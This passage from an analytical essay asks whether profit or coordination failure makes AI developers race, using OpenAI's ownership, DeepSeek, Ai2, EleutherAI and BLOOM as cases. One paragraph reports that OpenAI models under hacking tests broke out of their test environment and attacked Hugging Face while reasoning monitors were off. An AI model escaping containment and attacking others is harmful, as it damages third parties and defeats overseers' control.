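OpenAI now combines the last two forms. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26 per cent of the shares at that time, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and investors held 47 per cent. The foundation can't distribute profit to owners, but nearly three-quarters of the company belonged to people and firms without that restriction.

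The foundation's wealth also depends on the company. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. According to a tax filing reported by the Chinese news site TMTPost in December 2026, the foundation had total assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly in OpenAI shares. It gave away about $41 million that year. A 1 per cent rise in the company's value would add roughly $1.6 billion to the foundation's assets, nearly forty times that amount.

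By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion. Investors had valued the whole company at $852 billion in March, so the foundation's share had presumably fallen to a little under 24 per cent as the company issued new shares. In November, Interfax-Ukraine reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make a share of the same size worth about $290 billion.

OpenAI presented it as an advantage that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. A director who expects the foundation's grants to cure diseases has a charitable reason to want a higher share price. In Gan's terms, that director values the prize more without being greedy.

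The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Suppose the board must choose between a plan that would certainly multiply the share price by eight and a gamble with equal chances of multiplying it by sixteen or reducing it to zero. The foundation's existing shares are worth the same on average either way. But the warrant pays nothing under the safe plan and has an even chance of paying under the gamble, so a foundation that cared only about the average value of its assets would prefer the gamble.

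Some critics think the foundation's share is too small. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a fair deal would have left the foundation with more than half of the company. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit previously held most of the rights to OpenAI's profits. A larger share would have sent more of any profits to charity, but it would also have given the charity a larger financial stake in OpenAI's growth.

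The OpenAI Foundation can keep nearly all its assets in OpenAI shares because it still counts as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. Public charities don't have to spend a fixed percentage of their assets each year, but private foundations must spend about 5 per cent. On assets of $200 billion, that would be $10 billion a year, and the foundation would probably have to sell some shares to meet it.

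### Control over safety decisions

OpenAI's agreement with the state of California may restrain the company more than its foundation's nonprofit status does. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A committee of the foundation can halt a release even if the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no resistance.

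This committee's independence is still in doubt. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of the company, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue. If launching earlier to beat a rival counts as one, the directors must ignore the shareholders' interests when they set the date. If it counts as an ordinary business decision, they may consider those interests, and the agreement does little to stop profit from making the company race.

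The personal stakes of OpenAI's leaders don't follow from its legal form either. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has no shares, while its president, Greg Brockman, had a stake valued at nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, as NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports. If personal returns set the pace, the two men should want quite different schedules. Yet both signed a November 2026 essay, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Their signatures are weak evidence of what they want, because signing an essay requires little of either man.

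### DeepSeek, a company with one main owner

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is legally a company, but for years its money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and it had no outside investors to satisfy. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, Liang held nearly 90 per cent of DeepSeek until 2026. Whether it pursued profit therefore depended largely on him.

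In 2026 DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion in its first outside round, at a valuation of over $50 billion. Liang supplied about $3 billion of that. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026), most of the other investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, where they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested about $150 million directly and kept its voting rights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) later reported that registration records listed the technology company Tencent, a battery maker, two telecom operators and several investment firms as backers.

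Liang told investors that he puts research towards artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term profit. They have little power to change his mind because they can neither vote nor sell their stakes. Even so, Mint reports that some investors have pushed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users.

The motives of DeepSeek's founder can't be inferred from its prices. Output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs about 35 times as much as output from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, by The Decoder's calculation. A founder with no interest in profit might charge that little, but so might one who wanted to take customers from rivals and earn more later.

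Before 2026, anyone sorting AI developers by legal form would have called DeepSeek commercial and OpenAI's parent non-commercial, although outside investors had far more money at stake in OpenAI.

### Who gains from winning

The table below lists seven developers by legal form, source of money and who benefits if they win.

| Developer | Legal form | Main source of money | Who gains if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
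| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation controlled by a charity | Investors and customers | The foundation, Microsoft, employees and other investors |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Investors and customers | Founders, employees and investors, with some shares promised to public purposes |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's other businesses, chiefly advertising | Alphabet's shareholders |
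| DeepSeek | Private company | The founder's hedge fund, then outside investors as well from 2026 | Liang above all, then the new investors |
| Ai2, a research institute in Seattle | Nonprofit | Gifts from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his estate, and grants | No owner; its staff gain reputation, and others can use its open models |
| Apertus | Project of Swiss public institutions | Public money | No owner; the institutions gain reputation, and the public gets an open model |
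| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | State research body | The Abu Dhabi government | The government, through influence and local industry |

OpenAI and Anthropic would divide their gains more similarly than their legal forms suggest. In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company, if its stockholders agreed. It said that, with earlier commitments, roughly 20 per cent of its shares would go to the public good, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has an only slightly larger share of that company, even though Anthropic has no controlling charity. In both companies, other shareholders would receive most of the gains.

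The test requires a frontier developer with no private shareholders who would get rich if it won, and the table doesn't contain one. Ai2, Apertus and the Abu Dhabi institute have no such shareholders, but none of them is a frontier developer.

### How to tell whether a developer is racing

Nobody can observe how a developer would have behaved without rivals, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs of racing. These include how often a developer releases models, how long it tests them, how much computing power it devotes to safety, and whether it changes its plans after a rival's release.

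These signs can point in opposite directions. Imagine a nonprofit and a company with ten times as much computing power.

| Measure | Nonprofit | Company | Which seems to race more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 13 weeks | 39 weeks | Nonprofit |
| Testing before each release | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | Nonprofit |
| Testing as a share of the time between releases | 23% | 15% | Company |
| Share of computing power spent on safety | 4% | 2% | Company |
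| Computing power spent on safety, in units | 4 | 20 | Nonprofit |
| Release brought forward after a rival's launch | Not at all | By 8 weeks | Company |

Someone who wanted to blame profit could accurately report the two developers' testing as a share of the time between releases, while someone who wanted to clear profit of blame could report the same developers' testing in weeks, which would be just as accurate.

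The measures also have faults. Frequent releases may be small updates that need little testing. Developers decide for themselves what counts as safety work, so one that includes teaching a chatbot to refuse rude requests can report a high share of safety work. It is also hard to judge whether a model was tested for enough weeks without knowing how dangerous it might be.

A developer's reaction to a rival is the measure closest to the definition of racing. Google's release of Bard after ChatGPT is a good example, because Google also revised how much risk it would accept. But this measure can miss a developer that rivals have already pushed to its top speed. That developer may be racing harder than anyone, yet it can't go any faster when a competitor launches a model.

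Researchers also can't use release dates to measure progress on models that a developer keeps to itself. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI has said it will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If other developers did the same, researchers could compare the developers' pace between releases, but would still have to work out how much of it was due to rivals.

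OpenAI's conduct in 2026 looks cautious or hasty depending on the measure. In September it paused training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. Altman and Brockman said in a November essay that the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, according to Free Press Journal. The foundation also formally asked the company twice to delay releasing models, which suggests caution but implies that the company had planned to release them sooner.

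OpenAI appears to have acted hastily that summer. During tests of their hacking ability, its models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning weren't running on those tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued the company, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

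This incident happened during internal testing, so a measure based on release dates would miss it. Measuring weeks of testing would be worse, because the tests that led to the attack would count as evidence of caution.

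## Shared markets for researchers, computing power and money

A nonprofit laboratory has no shareholders, but it hires from the same pool of researchers and buys the same chips as for-profit companies. It also asks for money from people who have seen what those companies can build. Through these markets, one company's pursuit of profit can change a nonprofit laboratory's schedule.

### From a company's budget to a nonprofit's schedule

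Suppose a nonprofit pays 60 researchers $250,000 a year each and spends another $15 million a year on computing power. A rival company then raises money from investors, doubles its researchers' pay and triples the size of its experiments. The nonprofit could respond in several ways.

| Situation | Researchers | Pay | Computing | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company expands | 60 | $15 million | $15 million | $30 million |
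| Nonprofit matches the pay | 60 | $30 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| Nonprofit matches the pay and the experiments | 60 | $30 million | $45 million | $75 million |
| Nonprofit matches the pay on its old budget | 30 | $15 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| Nonprofit leaves pay alone | Those who stay | Up to $15 million | $15 million | Up to $30 million |

Matching the company's pay costs the nonprofit $15 million a year for the same work by the same 60 people. Matching the company's experiments too would raise its budget to two and a half times the old one. If it can't find the money, it can keep half of its researchers, or leave pay unchanged and risk losing some of them.

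Paying more for the same work doesn't make a laboratory move faster, and losing half its staff will probably slow it down. The pressure to hurry comes when the director tries to raise the missing $45 million. Donors who can give that much will want to know what they are paying for, and they can compare the nonprofit's work with the company's latest product. A director who needs to impress them has a reason to bring a demonstration forward and put off safety work that produces nothing to show. The nonprofit then moves faster than it would have if the company had made no progress, though nobody who works there wants to get rich or even to come first.

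Gan's formula gives an idea of how strong this pressure could be. Three nonprofits that don't care about winning and value only their own research would have no prize to compete for if donors funded them equally whatever happened. π would then be zero, and a laboratory would wait another month whenever that month was worth at least 0.75 per cent. If the donors instead divided half of their money equally and gave the other half to whichever laboratory won, the extra funding would be a prize, π would be one half, and the threshold would rise to 8.25 per cent, the same as for Gan's three companies.

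Donors can start a race among organisations that have no owners, even when no company is in the field. A company makes the race more expensive, because its investors' money raises the cost of hiring researchers and how large an experiment must be to be taken seriously. Nonprofits then need donors they could previously have done without.

A nonprofit can sometimes escape this pressure. One with a large endowment doesn't have to impress anybody, though it will be able to hire fewer researchers with its income each year as pay rises. Many people will also accept lower pay to work for a cause. If each researcher in the example values the nonprofit's mission at $100,000 a year, the nonprofit can match the company's offer of $500,000 with $400,000 and save $6 million. But if the company later offers $1 million, the nonprofit will have to pay $900,000. The researchers value the mission as much as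 before, but that value now offsets a tenth of the company's offer instead of a fifth.

Pay gaps between universities and AI developers are large. Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* in June 2026 that several well-known economists and philosophers had left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. American professors in philosophy, political science and economics have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. The nonprofit Ai2 offers $159,650 in *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, an advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher. The jobs differ too much for an exact comparison, but even a nonprofit evidently has to pay noticeably more than a professor's salary to hire people who can train language models.

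According to Hashim, access to the newest systems may tempt these academics even more than money, because they can get it only inside the companies that build them. If so, a nonprofit that matched every salary would still lose researchers who wanted to work at the largest scale. A company's spending on chips would also help it recruit, and a nonprofit that spent less on computing power would find it harder to hire.

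### What keeping up costs

Outsiders can't calculate exactly what a frontier model costs to build. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent. Their developers increasingly withhold the training code, the size of the dataset and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Without these details, the cost of a training run is hard to estimate. According to the news site GeekWire, frontier companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing power, but that covers much more than one training run.

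Models behind the frontier cost far less to build. Arcee, a small American company, spent six months and $20 million on a 400-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as one Meta released in 2025, according to Data Phoenix's *Arcee AI released a 400B parameter open source Llama 4 Maverick challenger*. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that the company bet much of its remaining cash on the model. A well-funded nonprofit could afford a few such models, but it would not be competing with the leading developers.

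For a nonprofit, the growth of these costs is a bigger problem than their current level. Stanford HAI finds that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Suppose that chips improve enough for a dollar to buy twice as much computing power every two years. A laboratory that wants to grow at the industry's rate must then multiply its computing budget by about 2.3 every year. If it spends $30 million in the first year, it needs $70 million in the second, about $160 million in the third and nearly $900 million in the fifth. The five-year total is about $1.5 billion, and a donor who gives $30 million a year would cover about a tenth of it.

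Investors can keep up with this growth in costs more easily than donors can. An investor who expects returns to grow as fast as costs has a reason to put in more each year, while a donor gets no financial return however well the laboratory does.

These shared markets may explain much of the concentration in the field. Industry produced over 90 per cent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Because the figure only counts models, it cannot show whether the companies were racing.

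### OpenAI as a nonprofit

OpenAI's early years are the best-documented case of a nonprofit trying to keep up with a company, but OpenAI chose most of the documents. Elon Musk, its former co-chair and one of its main donors, sued it in 2024 over its move away from the nonprofit form. In its defence, OpenAI (2024) published *OpenAI and Elon Musk* in March, and OpenAI (2024) released a longer collection of emails in December, some partly blacked out. The company wanted to show that Musk had favoured a for-profit company and that donations could never have been enough, so it was more likely to publish an email complaining about the lack of money than one suggesting that the laboratory could manage with what it had. Still, the emails are easier to believe because their figures date from long before the lawsuit and a few passages reflect badly on OpenAI.

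Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million when they started OpenAI in late 2015. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told them to announce a billion dollars and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit has raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If both sums are close to those limits, the total is about $135 million, less than a seventh of the announced billion. OpenAI gives no end date for these figures, so some of the money may have arrived after 2018.

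At first the laboratory's leaders didn't think that computing power would matter most. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive clusters of computers are less important. By June 2017 he was writing that 95 per cent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Extra computers had previously let a laboratory run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI, to run a single large experiment. Sutskever estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within a month or two.

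The following month he set out a plan for OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to the 5,000 it needed as soon as possible. The GPUs would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000, which was 20 times as many as OpenAI would have under the plan. He wanted OpenAI to have the best AI results each year, and he expected its need for funding to grow with the size of its results. The plan also called for the staff to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020. Half a year later, Brockman proposed 900 by the end of that year.

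OpenAI was already losing staff over pay in January 2018, when Brockman wrote to Musk, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." He also reported that possible backers had some interest in donating to OpenAI and a great deal of interest in investing in it. In the same email he called the moral high ground the laboratory's biggest tool and wanted it to try its best to remain a nonprofit, but he doesn't seem to have explained how it could do so and still attract that investment.

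Donors could also make demands. The nonprofit had no shareholders, but it depended on Musk for about a third of its donations. In the autumn of 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a possible for-profit company, Musk stopped paying, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. When Sutskever and Brockman objected, he replied that he would give nothing more until they committed to staying, since otherwise he would be a fool providing "free funding" for their start-up.

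Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, after proposing that it join his car company, Tesla, where it would have had a billion-dollar budget immediately. In December 2018 he wrote that OpenAI had zero chance of mattering compared with Google unless it changed dramatically. He said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Three months later OpenAI announced its capped-profit company.

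OpenAI's later account and its emails differ somewhat on how much money it needed. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that its leaders had understood in 2017 that success would take billions of dollars a year. But in an email that July, Sutskever estimated that all the hardware for artificial general intelligence would cost less than $10 billion, and he asked for no more than $18 million for the coming year. Both could be right, because he expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially. A budget of $18 million that triples every year passes a billion dollars in its fifth year. Even so, the donors could have paid for the next step. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth.

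If Altman was right, OpenAI could still have paid its staff and continued its research without outside money when it turned to investors, but it expected to fall far behind Google that way.

### Google's head start and the need for capital

OpenAI's hurry could have come from rivalry with Google or from its dependence on capital, and the emails contain good evidence for both.

The evidence for rivalry is older than the evidence for a need for money. In February 2016 Musk warned that DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, was becoming more likely every year to build a truly intelligent machine. He wanted a strong sense of urgency at OpenAI and a significant result within six to nine months, so that talented people would take notice. OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions only about a year later, so that conclusion can't have started the urgency. In September 2017 Sutskever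 and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence, and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could create one. In the Armstrong model, this belief corresponds to an enmity close to 1. People who hold it would hurry even if a donor gave them unlimited funds.

But Musk took DeepMind's chances seriously because of its resources, which came from Google's profits. Someone who blames an economy run on private capital can argue that without those profits Musk would have had nobody to fear. That may be true of DeepMind, but Musk and Brockman were also worried about China in July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and suggested this might be another reason to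 change course.

A passage in the same September 2017 email supports the simplest version of the profit explanation, in which people hurry because they expect to get rich. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the idea of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions in the negotiations. They had paid too little attention to who would control the company because they thought their own shares would be good enough. OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no shares to give, but its leaders were already thinking about the shares they expected to get, so it was a poor test of whether profit drives the race well before it had any investors.

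It is harder to say how much of OpenAI's speed came from racing its rivals. Sutskever thought in 2017 that enough computing power would give a real chance of artificial general intelligence within several years. Someone who believes that might want 5,000 GPUs even if Google had none. None of OpenAI's plans describe what it would have done without rivals. Brockman told a donor in January 2018 that OpenAI should put increasing effort into controlling AI and was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", but this statement of intent is weak evidence of how the laboratory behaved.

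OpenAI therefore fits the coordination-failure explanation and the system-level profit explanation about equally well. Sutskever's remark about clusters suggests why it is hard to choose between them. He was describing the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to be competitive, which depended on what Google was using. OpenAI could have done useful research on its 600 GPUs if it had no rival, and it could have matched Google without an investor if computing power had been free. It needed billions because it aimed to keep up with Google and doing so was expensive, so the need cannot be divided into a share for each cause.

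### Ai2 in 2026

Ai2 faced a similar choice eight years later and made the opposite decision. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, started the institute in Seattle in 2014, and by 2026 it had about 200 people. It is best known for its Olmo language models. Most developers of open models publish only the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Ai2 also publishes the training data and code so that others can reproduce its work.

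On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing power. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money.

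Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two of its research leaders. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 people there, including the core of the Olmo team. They joined a group that Microsoft had set up to build its own advanced models, partly to depend less on OpenAI. Ai2 had a staff of 200, but it couldn't easily replace these people.

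Pay and computing power were probably not the only reasons for the departures. Allen's company and later his estate used to fund Ai2. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up at Allen's instruction. People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's general annual budget with funding for specific proposals, and that they expected it to favour practical applications over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its strategies. The claim that the fund prefers applied work therefore comes from unnamed sources, though Ai2's later projects are consistent with it.

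Hilf said that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded. Ai2 also had $152 million over five years from the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government agency, and the chipmaker Nvidia, to build open models for scientific research. GeekWire reported that in May Ai2 started using a new cluster of Nvidia chips near Austin, the first large result of that award. But the award averages about $30 million a year. Starting at $30 million and increasing spending as fast as the industry would cost roughly ten times as much over five years.

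Since then Ai2 has moved further from the most expensive work. In November 2026 Google gave it about $5 million and another $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, 2026). At the end of that month Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models for studying how language models learn. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, and Arcee's $20 million model has about 150 times as many. A day later, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* described a research assistant with 4 billion parameters. These projects are useful, but a developer trying to overtake Google would not choose them.

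People who have worked at Ai2 disagree about how close it was to the frontier. Peter Clark, who took over as interim chief executive, said on Ai2's website in May that its projects prove "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". Nathan Lambert, who left in June, led Olmo's post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant. He wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo was obviously far from the frontier in performance, even among models of its size. Clark may have been thinking of research methods, where a small model can still be original. Lambert's judgement on performance is more convincing because he helped build the models and had every reason to be proud of them.

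Lambert's account also suggests that Ai2 watched its rivals. In 2024 his team set out to improve on Meta's post-training, starting from the same base model. He regrets that Ai2 reacted too slowly when other developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July of 2025 and let the date slip, partly because it had a chance to train a bigger model, a choice that would have been hard for a laboratory desperate to be early.

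### The price of not keeping pace

In Alexander's multipolar trap, competitors must match their rivals or drop out. Ai2 stopped competing at the largest scale and lost researchers to a company that had continued. The coordination-failure explanation predicts this outcome.

The case of Ai2 counts against the strongest system-level version of the profit explanation, in which private capital makes every developer race. Ai2 lost some of its best people to private capital but didn't speed up. The case is consistent with a weaker version, in which private capital makes developers either race or leave the frontier. That version is very close to what Alexander says about any trap. It adds that investors' money determines how much it costs to stay at the frontier, which is compatible with the coordination-failure explanation.

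Ai2 also gives some support to the firm-level version. It had no owners who would lose money if it fell behind, so its board could ask whether keeping pace was a good use of funds, and its main backer could prefer climate and health research to larger models. The directors of a listed company would have found either position hard to explain to shareholders. But if Ai2's backer had spent $2 billion a year on competing with the largest companies, the foundation's money would have run out in about a year and a half. We therefore can't tell whether Ai2 held back because it had no owners or because it couldn't afford to compete.

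Neither the NSF nor Nvidia holds shares in Ai2, but both had reasons to want progress when they made the award. In Ai2's announcement, the head of the NSF described the investment as a way to secure American leadership in science and technology, and Nvidia sells the chips the models run on. A nonprofit's large backers can therefore care who is ahead in AI even if they don't expect a dividend.

The departures also matter for the wider race. Gan calculated that one cautious laboratory out of three would achieve about a quarter of what a common rule could. The calculation was based on the cautious laboratory's computers staying idle or going to safety work, and it didn't account for researchers leaving. At least ten former Ai2 researchers now work on advanced models at Microsoft, with far more computing power than they had before. Perhaps Microsoft would have hired ten equally good people elsewhere,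 since it had already recruited from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If not, Ai2's decision not to compete has probably sped up Microsoft's work.

Not everyone who leaves a nonprofit goes to a company, though. Lambert wrote that he had come very close to taking a job in industry and didn't blame those who did. He now runs Trillium Labs, another nonprofit that works on open models, according to Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*. A nonprofit that steps back from the frontier can keep researchers who care more about open science than scale, but it will tend to lose those who most want to build the largest models, the people companies in the race most want to hire.

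## How open projects depend on the firms they are compared with

Volunteer and academic projects avoid some of the costs that pushed Ai2 away from the frontier. Their members work unpaid or on university salaries, and they usually borrow their computers. Many of them publish everything they build. But the best-known ones set out to copy a company's model, so the company influenced what they built, how large it was and when they could start. They are therefore not a good test of whether developers without owners race.

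Copying can hide the effect of profit on speed, a distortion called interference. Suppose a company would release a new model every 24 months without investors and every 12 months with them. Volunteers finish a copy of each model ten months after its release, so their copies come out at the same intervals as the company's models. An observer who compares the volunteers with the company will find the same pace in either case and conclude that investors make no difference, even though investors have doubled the pace of both.

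### EleutherAI and GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but did not publish its weights. That July some hobbyists started a server on the chat platform Discord to build their own version, and soon named their group EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Phang, Bradley and three other members wrote in *EleutherAI* (2022) that people joined because they wanted the public to have a similarly capable model to use and study, so that outsiders could examine its dangers. In a history of its first year, the group also wrote that its founders had nothing better to do at the height of the pandemic.

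Google lent EleutherAI chips through a research programme. In January 2021 CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, agreed to supply enough GPUs for a model as large as GPT-3 without payment. In return, EleutherAI promised to thank CoreWeave prominently, make a version of the model that was easier to run, and publish the weights. EleutherAI's announcement said CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, so commercial rivalry helped supply a project that had no commercial aim.

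EleutherAI published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, and then a series of models with 1.3, 2.7, 6 and 20 billion parameters. The largest came out in early 2022 and had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. EleutherAI wrote at the time that a worldwide chip shortage had delayed it for months. Its release date is therefore poor evidence of how much anyone was hurrying.

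OpenAI's influence on what EleutherAI chose to build is much easier to see. The group was formed to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3, and Phang and colleagues say that newly released work tends to prompt its new projects. In 2021, for example, some members began reproducing AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

But a project can follow a company without racing it. Without GPT-3, EleutherAI would probably not have built a large language model. If it was racing, it would have worked more slowly had OpenAI announced GPT-3 and then stopped. There is little reason to think it would have, because its target would not have moved. Members could turn a new idea into an experiment very quickly, and even had a channel called "speedrun". Yet they left their first two trained models on their hard drives for months because they thought of them as practice, which a group desperate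 to be first would not have done.

EleutherAI also changed direction once there was less to copy. It became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff. EleutherAI says that as public access to large models improved, it broadened its work beyond training and releasing models to include studying the questions they raise. This change suggests that its members mainly wanted access to such models, rather than to beat the companies that make them.

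### BLOOM

BigScience was a research collaboration that more than 1,200 people signed up for. It grew out of talks between Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, and the two organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) recount in *BigScience* that the participants quickly settled on a model with around 100 billion parameters. The request for computing time proposed a model about as large as recent ones, and the paper gives GPT-3 as an example.

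The finished model, BLOOM, came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) say they wanted to publish a multilingual model that performed about as well as recent systems, and to document how they made it. They also wanted people outside a few rich companies to have a say in the technology. They released the model and code under a licence meant to limit harmful uses, along with 223 of the 498 parts of the training data. BLOOM's model card, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, lists the French government, Hugging Face and the contributors' own organisations as funders.

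The French grant was worth a million hours on an Nvidia A100, a type of GPU. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team used this budget to choose BLOOM's exact size, so only the rough scale came from GPT-3. The team also took many of its training settings from GPT-3 and compared its test models with OpenAI's.

The BLOOM team itself chose to train the model on 46 languages, even though its own test had shown that adding languages could lower English scores. In that test, which used small models, training on 13 languages instead of English alone lowered the average score on English tasks from 41.7 to 38.6 per cent, where guessing would score 33.3. If the team had mainly wanted to beat OpenAI on the usual English tests, it would have trained BLOOM on English alone.

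BigScience had to hurry because of the supercomputer's timetable, and would have faced the same deadline if it had been the only developer. Working groups had to find, prepare and analyse the training data in parallel, although each step depended on the one before. They also planned an international organisation to govern the data, but couldn't fully establish it before training began. A researcher who measured racing by unfinished safety or governance work would probably mistake BigScience for a racing developer.

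EleutherAI and BLOOM are also not independent cases. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI was one of BLOOM's major contributors, and the BLOOM team tested its designs with EleutherAI's software. Citing both as ownerless developers that built ever larger models largely counts the influence of GPT-3 twice.

### Companies that publish their models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. EleutherAI's models and BLOOM are open-weight, but so are many models that companies publish for commercial reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports that Nvidia says it has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI hardware, so it benefits from free models because people need hardware to run them. When a company hurries to publish a model for this reason, its behavior is not evidence of how developers act without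 a profit motive.

Some organisations are hard to classify as either nonprofit or commercial. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which covers 14 open projects, describes Cohere Labs as a nonprofit research laboratory affiliated with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. BigScience had no owners to pay, but Hugging Face helped start and fund it, and more models gave people more to find on Hugging Face's site.

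### What full publication would do to a race

Gan also used his model of three racing labs to work out what would happen if every lab immediately published its findings about making AI more capable. All three would then build on one shared frontier. No lab could get ahead, so hurrying would no longer improve its odds of winning the prize, and the contest effect would disappear.

The hazard externality would disappear too if the frontier were shared. A lab with its own private frontier loses the full 0.25 per cent by finishing a month later, but lowers the total hazard by only a third of V, the value of a month. With a shared frontier, the same cut in the lab's research delays all three labs by a third of a month, so the lab loses only a third of 0.25 per cent and the hazard still falls by a third of V. The lab therefore accepts the delay if V is at least 0.25 per cent a month, the same threshold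 as under a common rule. Removing the contest alone would leave the threshold at 0.75 per cent.

Gan assumes that the prize would stay as large as before, and concludes that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule even though they would still be companies. This seems to favour the coordination-failure explanation, since the race ends while the profit motive remains. In practice, though, a company that gives away its findings will probably earn less from them, so full publication would weaken the profit motive as well as the contest. If the companies then slowed down, supporters of both explanations could claim to have predicted it.

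In the model, sharing doesn't speed AI up, even though labs can build on each other's work. This is because all the labs now prefer the same slow pace, and more productive research just lets them reach it with less effort.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal:

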